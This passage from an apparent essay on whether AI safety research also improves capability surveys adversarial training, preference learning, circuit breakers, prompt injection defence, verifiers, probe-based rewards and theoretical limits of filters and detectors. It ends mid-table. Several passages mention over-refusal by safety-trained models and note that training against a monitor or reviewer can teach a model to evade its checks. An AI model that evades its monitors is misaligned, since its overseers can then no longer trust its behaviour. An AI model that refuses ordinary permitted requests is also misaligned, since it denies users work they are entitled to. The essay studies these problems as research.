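The gains tend to be larger on tasks with less training data, as Tsipras and colleagues found when models were trained on few images. RTE and MNLI test the same kind of inference, but SMART helped seven times as much on RTE, which has less data. Scores on small tasks are also noisier, and BERT had more room to improve on some of them, so the amount of data may not fully explain the larger gains.

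The benefit is not guaranteed either. *BERTer* (2024) describes a small project in which SMART's smoothness penalty improved only one of three tasks, recognising paraphrases. In both FreeLB and SMART, researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, so a copy's improvement at judging grammar, for example, does not make it a better general-purpose model.

ALUM comes closer to a general gain because it also applies adversarial training during pretraining, before the model specialises. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), which introduced ALUM, reports that it made BERT and RoBERTa more robust and substantially more accurate on a wide range of language tasks. Adding adversarial fine-tuning improved them further. The method serves safety but also directly improves capability, and every later use of a model pretrained this way benefits.

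### Did robustness papers improve accuracy?

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside claimed that almost no work on adversarial robustness had improved accuracy. For image classifiers, the evidence mostly supports them. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, says that adversarial training generally reduces accuracy on unaltered images and treats AdvProp as an exception. It also mentions a few other methods that used adversarial images to improve performance, some of which learn partly from unlabelled data. Most of these exceptions come from researchers whose goal was accuracy.

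The claim is less well supported for language. Hendrycks and Woodside made an exception only for hand-written attacks, but FreeLB, SMART and ALUM use automated attacks on embeddings, and all three papers reported gains. These gains were modest on large datasets, though, and none of the three methods attacks a model with text that a person could type.

The claim is also about the share of papers that advanced capability, which is a poor measure of total spillover. Suppose 99 robustness papers have no effect on capability and the hundredth leads to a training method that every developer adopts. Almost none of the papers would have advanced capability, but the field would have advanced it a lot. Robustness research doesn't seem to have produced anything on that scale. AdvProp's improvement of 0.7 points was useful in 2019, but by early 2023 the best ImageNet classifier was almost six points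 ahead of AdvProp's strongest model.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers now train one model to handle almost any request, whereas BERT and RoBERTa answered narrow test questions. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic measured how training on human preferences affected such general models. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and reinforcement learning uses those predictions as the reward.

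Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used human feedback to retrain OpenAI's GPT-3. The model's scores fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this loss an alignment tax, and recovered much of it by mixing in updates based on GPT-3's original training data. Yet people preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

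Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of different sizes. The small models became worse at general benchmarks. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters became better at answering questions without worked examples, and did about as well as before with them. As with AdvProp, only the larger models benefited from the training.

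Whether these results show spillover depends on what counts as capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika include helpfulness and carrying out instructions, so by their standard the gain was very large, even where benchmark scores fell. Someone who counts only knowledge and reasoning would see a small loss or a small gain. Training on people's preferences probably made the large models better at recognising what users were asking for, which let users draw on knowledge the models already had. It probably didn't teach the models many new facts.

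This training rewards safety, but it also rewards good answers to all sorts of other requests, such as writing emails and code. Training for harmlessness alone might have had quite a different effect, since a model can be harmless by refusing everything.

### Fixing one kind of failure

More recent methods often target a single class of failure and try to leave everything else alone. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrain a model so that its internal activations go off course when it begins to produce harmful text. Their loss has two parts:

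$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{old}},h_{\text{new}})\big)+c_r\,\big\|g_{\text{old}}-g_{\text{new}}\big\|.$$

The first part applies to harmful text and pushes the retrained model's activations $h_{\text{new}}$ away from the original model's $h_{\text{old}}$ until they no longer point in similar directions. The second part applies to harmless text and keeps the new activations $g_{\text{new}}$ close to the old ones. The numbers $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance between the two parts.

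On two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, this cut the success rate of a range of attacks by almost 90%. General benchmark scores changed by about 1% or less. Such a small change isn't surprising, because the second part of the loss penalises any change in how the model handles ordinary text, for better or worse.

Latent adversarial training looks much more like FreeLB. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2024) trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker alters its internal activations to bring out a harmful answer. It also trains the model on ordinary requests to keep it useful. Jailbreaks became less effective, and scores on general benchmarks changed little.

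Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) tackled prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads. Their method, *SecAlign*, trains the model on such documents to prefer an answer that follows the user's instructions over one that follows the attacker's. The injections they tested then succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the model remained about as useful as before, measured mainly by the quality of single answers. An agent that reads hundreds of web pages during a task could also finish the task more often if it ignored hidden instructions.

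Narrow retraining can still make a model much less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned to reason at length before answering and trained it to refuse harmful requests. When the training examples contained only a very brief thought followed by a refusal, the model gave almost no harmful answers, but its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 30 percentage points, probably because the short examples also taught it to think less. When the examples contained longer reasoning, accuracy fell by only about seven points, but the model gave many more harmful answers than it did after training on the short examples.

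*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reported a much better trade-off than *Safety Tax*. It used 1,000 carefully chosen examples in which the model reasons about safety policies before it answers. Safety scores rose by 40% on average, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. Both papers covered the same subject, so the form and quality of the examples, along with the choice of models and tests, must account for much of the difference.

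Two methods from OpenAI are harder to classify as narrow or broad. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues trained reasoning models to recall the company's written safety policies and work out how they apply to a request. The resulting model, o1, resisted more jailbreaks than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 was much better at reasoning because of factors other than this safety training, so the comparison is better evidence of how capability helps safety than of how safety training helps capability.

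In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe training that rewards the most helpful answer OpenAI's policies allow. Earlier training had mostly taught the model either to comply or to refuse. With the new training, a model might explain the general chemistry of fireworks without giving a recipe. They found that answers became both safer and more helpful. The gain in helpfulness mainly affects sensitive requests, and some of it only undoes the over-refusal that earlier safety training had caused.

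### Does breadth predict spillover?

Capability gains seem to depend more on what the training rewards than on whether it changes the weights. FreeLB and latent adversarial training both disturb the numbers inside a language model and train it to respond correctly anyway. FreeLB rewards right answers to ordinary questions about language and makes the model better at them, while latent adversarial training rewards refusals and barely changes general scores. Likewise, training on human preferences made models much more useful because it rewarded useful answers, whereas circuit breakers reward the model for staying the same on harmless inputs.

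Broad training makes a general gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mądry and colleagues trained on every picture in the dataset and rewarded the correct label each time, yet their classifier became less accurate. Whether such training helps also depends on the strength of the attack, the size of the model and the amount of data.

The breadth of the training data is a poor guide to how much capability a model loses in retraining. A few examples about a single topic can teach a model a habit that it applies everywhere, such as cutting its reasoning short. This fits the earlier experiments in which training on risky financial advice changed a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations. Using narrow training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of a model's behaviour will stay the same.

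The flat scores after narrow retraining are also partly due to researchers' choices. Researchers add terms to the loss that keep the model close to its original state, try several settings, and choose one that preserves benchmark scores. They would struggle to persuade anyone to use a method that greatly reduced capability. The published results are therefore a biased sample of what happens when people retrain models, but they do show that a developer who wants to avoid spillover can often do so.

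A developer can judge how broad a training set is before training starts by estimating how many of its examples would reward a model just for being better at ordinary work. Almost none would in a set of refusals about nerve agents, but nearly all might in a set of agent tasks that teach the model not to delete the wrong files.

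## When does a detector become a way to improve the model?

To retrain a model, a developer needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and a detector of mistakes can provide it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes three uses for such detectors: measuring how well a robot performs, choosing among the actions it could take, and supplying scores for training it or selecting its training data. Measurement alone doesn't make the robot more capable, but the other two uses can. Developers use detectors of language models' mistakes in the same ways. Whether a safety detector is useful for improving a model depends mainly on whether its score is related to the quality of the model's ordinary work.

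### Choosing among several attempts

Suppose a model solves a maths problem on 30% of its attempts. A verifier, which is a detector of wrong answers, accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 7 of the 70 wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt, the final answer is right about 79% of the time (27/34). This takes about three attempts on average and raises accuracy by 49 percentage points without changing the model's weights.

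By the rejection-rate bound, a filter that rejects one attempt in a thousand couldn't raise accuracy above 30.1%.

A high rejection rate makes a large gain possible, but doesn't guarantee one. If a detector accepts right attempts at a rate of $s$ and wrong ones at a rate of $f$, then

$$\text{odds of a right answer after filtering}=\frac{s}{f}\times\text{odds before}.$$

The verifier in the example multiplies the odds by nine, from 3:7 to 27:7. A detector that rejected 66% of attempts regardless of whether they were right would have $s=f$, so the odds would stay at 3:7.

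The verifier also can't do much for a model that rarely succeeds. If only 1% of attempts are right, the same verifier raises accuracy to about 8%. Trying again also gains nothing if the 30% is an average over problems the model always solves and problems it never solves. The verifier will eventually accept a wrong answer to every problem the model never solves.

Developers often generate a fixed number $n$ of attempts and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-$n$ selection. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula mentioned earlier, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, is an upper limit on the resulting policy's KL divergence from the original. Researchers had often treated it as the exact divergence. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and the verifier prefers one of them. With enough attempts, the system almost always gives the preferred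 answer, but its divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing as $n$ increases.

A modest divergence can come with a large gain in capability. With a perfect verifier, choosing the best of eight attempts would raise accuracy on the invented problem from 30% to 94%. The divergence would be at most 1.20 by the formula, far less than the 4.6 needed to stop a jailbreak that works 99% of the time.

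### A verifier for school maths

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of selection. They collected 8,500 school maths problems, now known as GSM8K, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on worked solutions. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each test problem, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one.

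The verifier improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. It didn't help with few training problems, but with more it soon outperformed fine-tuning alone. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a fine-tuned model without a verifier would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems.

Better training data made that estimate obsolete, but verifiers remained useful. *TinyGSM* (2023) started with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that solved 44.6% of the GSM8K test problems. Fine-tuning on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5 raised this by about 24 points, to 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised it by about another 13, to 81.5%.

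In the OpenAI experiment, performance improved with the number of attempts up to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Picking the highest score out of hundreds has a similar effect to attacking the verifier, even though nobody was trying to.

Research on robust detectors could therefore also improve capability. A verifier that is harder to fool can choose from more attempts before its mistakes outweigh the benefit. If the techniques that protect a safeguard classifier from jailbreaks also worked for verifiers, they could make models better at maths, though the experiment didn't test this. Such techniques would be in demand. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that repeated attempts produce right answers far faster than selection methods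 can exploit them. In its own tests of AI agents, the remaining room for improvement was in choosing attempts rather than generating them.

### Verifiers in current systems

The choice of detector can make a large difference to a coding agent's success rate. In *SWE-World* (2026), an agent made eight attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A single attempt succeeded 55.0% of the time. Using a new verifier to choose among the eight raised the success rate to 68.2%, while two older verifiers raised it to only 59.4% and 59.6%. The agent was the same in each case, so the better detector accounted for the gap of almost nine points.

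Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found similar gains with up to 32 attempts per problem. Their verifier reads the full record of an agent's work and estimates the probability that the agent solved the problem. It raised the success rate of one Qwen coding model from 51.6% to 62.0% and of a stronger one from 67.0% to 74.6%. They warn that the tests used to judge fixes are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem. Some of the improvement may therefore come from predicting which code will pass the tests rather than from finding better code.

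In mathematics, a verifier often sends work back for revision. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Google's Aletheia, in which a generator writes a proof, a verifier checks it and a reviser tries to fix it. Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose solutions were unpublished at the time. Another system that checks and refines its work solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The models it used did much worse without it.

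Some systems also assign checking to separate agents. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, where one agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Danus and Ansatz, accept intermediate claims without a formal proof once a language model has reviewed them. If the model wrongly accepts a claim, every later argument that relies on it could also be wrong.

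### From selection to training

Best-of-$n$ selection requires $n$ attempts every time someone asks a question. A developer can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the selected answers, as Meta did with Llama 2. The model then tends to produce such answers on the first attempt. Fine-tuning is retraining, so the rejection-rate bound no longer applies.

Reinforcement learning can use the detector's score directly as a reward. Shum and colleagues trained a coding agent this way, and its solve rate was three percentage points higher than that of an agent rewarded only on test results.

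But a detector that is good at selection may be a poor reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose among its attempts. Training went smoothly with the first but became unstable and collapsed with the second. Selection depends only on which attempt ranks highest, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts, so it also matters whether a mediocre attempt scores higher than a bad one. The verifier that worked for training had an AUROC 0.095 higher and about a third of the calibration error.

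Researchers working on anomaly detection and calibration try to improve these properties. Hendrycks and Woodside expected such work to have little spillover, but a better-calibrated verifier could be more useful for training another model. Comparing two verifiers that differ in several ways can't show how much calibration alone contributes.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) went further in combining detector and policy. Mathematicians graded proofs as sound (1), sound apart from small errors or omissions (0.5) or fundamentally wrong (0), and the team trained a verifier to predict the grades. A verifier could earn a high reward by predicting the right grade and inventing errors to justify it, so the team trained another model to check whether the errors it reported were real.

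They then trained a model to write proofs and criticise them. For answers in the required format, the reward was

$$0.76\times\text{proof grade}+0.24\times\text{quality of self-criticism},$$

where the self-criticism had to predict the verifier's grade and describe real errors. In each round, the proof writer began with the verifier's weights, so the detector literally became the starting point for the policy.

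In the final tests, the same model wrote and checked the proofs. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American university competition where the top human score was 90. The result reflects both training and a lot of computation at test time, and Shao and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two.

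### Turning a monitor into a reward

None of these projects shows safety research spilling over into capability, because their purpose was to build better problem solvers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Features as Rewards*. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and they trained a model with probes, which researchers normally use to monitor models. They borrowed the probes' design from recent research on monitoring.

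The aim was to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates from the model's activations whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must choose whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores supply most of the reward for reinforcement learning. The model itself also judges whether the response is readable and on topic.

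The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 of those percentage points to the retrained model making fewer false claims initially and 13 to its withdrawals and corrections. The other 35 come from inserting the withdrawals and corrections while the model is still writing its answer, which seems to make the model more careful in the rest of it.

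Without retraining, the original model reduced hallucinations by about 31% when it used the probes and inserted its own corrections. Retraining without the probes at run time reduced them by only 10%. In this experiment, adding a detector improved factual accuracy more than changing the weights did, although the two worked best together. Unlike the activation steering that failed to correct hallucinations in earlier experiments, this system prompts the model to reconsider a particular claim.

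Retraining hardly changed the model's general ability. Scores on the ten standard benchmarks fell by an average of 0.02 points. The largest changes were a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU and a rise from 26.3% to 27.3% on GPQA. The model also made about as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply learned to say less.

Making fewer false statements still counts as a gain in capability under Hendrycks and Mazeika's broad definition, which includes informativeness. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and graded the results, so some of the improvement could reflect errors it made in both tasks.

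The cost of training may matter more for future spillover than this one improvement. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 using the probes. A cheap detector could let developers train models on tasks whose answers are otherwise too expensive to check. But training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. They tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and found that the probes still worked after training.

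### Choosing what a model learns from

Detectors can also improve a model by filtering its data before training. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a common method in which researchers train a small classifier to tell high-quality reference text from ordinary web pages, score every collected page with it, and keep the highest-scoring pages.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used a classifier to filter pages by how educational they were. A model trained on the filtered pages matched the MMLU performance of one trained on a rival dataset, Matrix, with almost ten times fewer tokens. The two datasets differed in other ways, but training on the filtered pages also gave better results than training on the unfiltered collection they came from. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) removed low-quality text line by line, and models trained on the remaining text were more accurate on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with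 up to 25% less data. Its classifier was a newer version of DeBERTa, the model Redwood Research had trained to detect injuries in stories.

The kind of text the classifier rates highly affects what the new model becomes good at. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on the educational pages with models trained on the DataComp-LM selection, which includes more conversational text. The models trained on educational pages did better on MMLU and other exam-like tests, while those trained on the DataComp-LM selection did better on two common-sense tests.

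A filter for dangerous content has different effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched training data for terms related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two such terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using the same total number of tokens.

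O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models knew much less about topics relevant to biological weapons, and extensive fine-tuning on those topics didn't fully restore the knowledge. The filter removed a substantial share of the data but neither helped nor harmed general ability, presumably because the removed documents taught unrelated skills about as well as the rest. In contrast, a quality filter removes the pages that seem least useful for learning.

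### Weapons recipes and faulty code

The code reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent, began as a safety measure but is much easier to reuse than a weapons filter. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a monitor that catches severe bugs and vulnerabilities, whether accidental or intentional. The reviewer followed CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained in 2024 to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code.

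The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex writes entirely by itself in the cloud, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. Cunningham and colleagues report that their weapons classifiers refuse 0.05% of production traffic. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because a comment doesn't block a change the way a refusal blocks an answer, but the reviewer has many more chances to affect ordinary work.

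The rejection rate depends on both the detector and how developers use it. A developer could have a chatbot write 100 answers to every question and use a weapons classifier to choose the least suspicious one. This would discard 99% of the answers, but it wouldn't make the chatbot better at tax law, because the classifier's score doesn't depend on whether tax advice is correct. If the developer instead used a reviewer that can recognise faulty code to choose among 100 versions of a program, the resulting software would probably be better.

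The two detectors' labels also contain different kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's labels concern what a text is about, so a recipe that would fail in the laboratory may well get the same label as one that works. Shum and colleagues labelled their coding examples by running tests on the agents' work, so each label contains some information about how to complete the task. Reinforcement learning can pass that information on to the policy.

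A useful verifier needs many such labels. When the verifier in *SWE-RM* was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, it sometimes did worse as it had more attempts to choose from. With more than 20,000 examples, extra attempts generally helped. The labelled data may therefore be as valuable to other developers as the finished detector.

Developers can't always reuse a detector without changing it. Trębacz and colleagues want the deployed reviewer to make comments that maximise

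$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{checking}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where each $C$ is a cost, either saved by catching the error or imposed on the person reading the comment. During training, nobody has to read the comments, so OpenAI uses more sensitive checks that catch as many mistakes as possible. The company keeps the deployed reviewer separate partly because a model trained to please it might learn to write overly cautious code or to avoid its own checks.

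The reviewer and the code writer aren't completely separate, however, because they are the same underlying model doing different tasks. OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of that model, so this counts as retraining. Learning to find bugs might also help the model avoid them, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report an experiment that isolates this effect.

Some detectors fall between these two cases. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files might reject very few actions, but a developer could train a more competent agent on its examples, because they would show which files the agent needed. A detector of nerve agent recipes could help someone collect dangerous documents, which is a serious form of reuse, but it would add little to general capability.

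### Reusing the failures themselves

Developers can use the same adversarial examples to retrain a model or to train a detector. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the most valuable new data for the verifier were proofs whose errors it could miss in a single review. The team reviewed each proof many times, checked the reported errors and used the results as new labels. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely. The improved verifier then gave better rewards for writing proofs, so collecting the verifier's failures helped make the proof-writing model more capable.

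Redwood's adversarial sentences would have been less useful for this. Their labels recorded only whether someone got hurt, so training the story generator on them would mainly have taught it to avoid violence.

O'Brien and colleagues show that data assembled to make models forget dangerous knowledge can also be used to restore it. They used a collection of biology papers that other researchers had assembled for this kind of forgetting to draw up the list of terms for their filter. Later, they fine-tuned their models on the same papers to see how much of the knowledge an attacker could restore. Only people who register can get the collection, which makes this kind of reuse harder but also slows down other safety researchers.

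## Does strong detection need the same advances as strong performance?

Detection research can't stay separate from capability research if both depend on the same breakthroughs, even if nobody reuses a detector to improve a model. Theorists have proved that some kinds of detection are nearly as hard as the tasks they seem to avoid. In practice, though, most detectors have relied on existing capabilities.

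### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that noticing that someone has tampered with a picture and working out what it showed before are closer in difficulty than they look, though the first seems easier. His "detector" is a classifier that can reject a picture instead of labelling it, which corresponds to a policy and a detector working together. It is robust on a picture $x$, up to distance $\varepsilon$, if it gives $x$ the correct label $y$ and either rejects or correctly labels every altered picture within that distance.

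From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes half as large. When it receives a picture $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered, it takes up to two steps:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$ and returns the label if the detector accepts the picture.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, it searches the pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. If there is none, it guesses.

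The proof is short. Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label is right, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, there is at least one accepted picture to find, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. The search may come across some other accepted picture $x'$ first, but

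$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so $x'$ is also close enough to $x$ for its label to be right. The new classifier therefore withstands attacks on every picture where the detector was robust. Engineers use the same reasoning for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

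Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any picture that has a differently labelled picture within $\varepsilon/2$. This lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the detector accepts and correctly labels one only if the classifier withstands every attack on it of size up to $\varepsilon/2$. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained against attacks of size 8 would become a detector that withstands attacks of size 16 but correctly labels only about 42% of unaltered pictures, down from almost 80%.

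### Possible but impractical

The search in the second step makes Tramèr's classifier too slow to be practical. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If the detector withstands changes of up to 8 in each value, the classifier has to search changes of up to 4, which gives nine options per value and about $10^{2931}$ pictures. A cleverer search wouldn't try them all, but no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted picture when the detector is a neural network. The theorem therefore connects what is possible for detectors with what is possible for classifiers, but doesn't provide a practical way to turn one into the other.

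The construction does have a practical implication for data, because it needs no new training examples. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation. Adversarial training can already produce networks that correctly classify every attacked picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, but these networks still misclassify many new attacked pictures. If he is right, a detector far better than today's robust classifiers would have to learn more from the same training pictures than researchers on robust classification have managed to extract.

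He used this as a plausibility check on 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One supposedly missed at most 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly rejected at most 20% of ordinary pictures, while its classifier mislabelled 5%. Even if those errors never overlapped, the system would be robust on at least 56% of pictures. The best robust classifier reached 10% against changes half as large. Most teams had tested only fixed attacks, and attackers who adapted to the detectors later broke many of them. Where robustness is mathematically guaranteed, the results match the theorem closely: a detector is robust on 37% of pictures, and a classifier on 39% against changes half as large.

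None of this ties detection closely to general capability. On unaltered pictures, Tramèr's classifier differs from the detector only where the detector raised a false alarm, so its accuracy can rise by no more than the false alarm rate. It mainly gains resistance to attack, and adversarial training that makes image classifiers resistant usually lowers their ordinary accuracy. The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for classifiers also applies to detectors, for changes twice as large. Strong detection of altered pictures therefore seems to need advances in robustness, most of which haven't made classifiers better at ordinary work.

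The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Stickers placed on an object are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which does not obey it. A jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt, so the theorem has little bearing on chatbots.

### Filters that compute less than the model

The closest result for chatbots concerns computing power. Developers usually want a filter that uses much less of it than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models can't be made safe with such a filter. They assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and screens prompts without access to the model's weights. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers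 working in parallel.

Under those assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a set of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. A similar proof covers filters that check answers, even those with more computing power than the model, but it assumes a kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can measure directly.

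These theorems prove only that filters fail for some possible model, so they don't show how often filters fail for the models people use. Ball and colleagues grant that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they respond that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. They add that an external filter ought to work for any model if the filter's makers can't inspect the model's internals.

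In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that a developer can't rely on external filters that use much less computing power than the model they filter. They note that the largest of Meta's Llama Guard safeguard classifiers has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots.

More computing power is different from a new advance, though. A developer could meet the requirement by using a second copy of the model as the filter. This might double the running costs, but nobody would learn from it how to build a more capable model.

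Ball and colleagues argue that if a filter is as powerful as the model, someone has to make sure the filter itself is safe, and a developer who can do that might as well use the filter in place of the model. They are responding to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could screen the actions of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If nobody has yet built a trustworthy system that intelligent, building one could involve a great deal of capability research.

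The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to a probe, because a probe reads the policy's internal activations and so uses the policy's own computation. A probe could still miss some attacks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes another limit in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*. A new proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, shows that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every attacker who adapts to it. Developers therefore have to keep looking for failures and updating their detectors. This takes labour and new examples, but a team can do it for years without making any model more capable. Redwood Research did this on a small scale with its story filter.

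### Learning to spot the unfamiliar

Anomaly detection is also difficult because the training data may contain no anomalies. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm trained only on ordinary examples can, given enough of them, get arbitrarily close to the best available detector. Except in trivial cases, no algorithm can do this if ordinary inputs and anomalies could follow any distributions.

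The problem is easiest to see when some inputs could be either ordinary or anomalous. Let $\alpha$ be the share of anomalies in deployment. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be detector $h$'s error rate on ordinary inputs, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its error rate on anomalies, and $R^{\alpha}(h)$ its error rate on the mixture. Fang and colleagues prove that if the algorithm has to cope with any value of $\alpha$, learning is possible only if

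$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $\inf_h$ means the lowest error rate that any available detector can approach. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on anomalies, so the right-hand side is zero. But every detector makes some mistakes on the ambiguous inputs, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails. Whether it is better to accept or reject those inputs depends on how common anomalies are, and ordinary examples contain no information about that.

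Learning to detect anomalies can fail even when they don't overlap with ordinary data, because the same ordinary examples are compatible with anomalies in endlessly many places. Fang and colleagues show that detectors based on standard fully connected networks can learn all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are so many possible pictures that the result is little help in practice. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when the anomalies clearly differ from the ordinary pictures in both content and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to AUROC and again found that detection is impossible in some settings and learnable in others.

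*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reached more optimistic results by relaxing the definition of learnability. The stricter definition requires one limit on the number of examples needed in every case, while the relaxed one lets that number depend on what the ordinary data look like. Detection then becomes learnable whenever a fixed minimum distance separates ordinary inputs from anomalies, but it isn't enough that the two don't overlap.

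General capability could affect this distance. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that anomalies may be well separated from ordinary data in the internal representations of a suitably trained network. A better network might place huskies far from wolves where a worse one mixes them up, which fits Vaze and colleagues' finding that better classifiers often made better detectors. But the theorems require only the separation, which a developer may be able to get from an existing network.

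Limits on learnability are also less of an obstacle for a safeguard classifier, because its developer has examples of what it should block. These limits matter more for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Guard models that reason first

Some recent detectors use general reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two guard models that the company fine-tuned from its open-weight gpt-oss models. A developer writes a policy in plain language and can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. The guard then reasons about whether a text breaks the policy before giving a verdict.

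OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this kind of guard when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when there are too few labelled examples to train one, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. General reasoning can therefore partly replace labelled data.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting a prediction as correct only if it was right about all of them. CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard* relays the results:

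| Model | Before safeguard training | After safeguard training |
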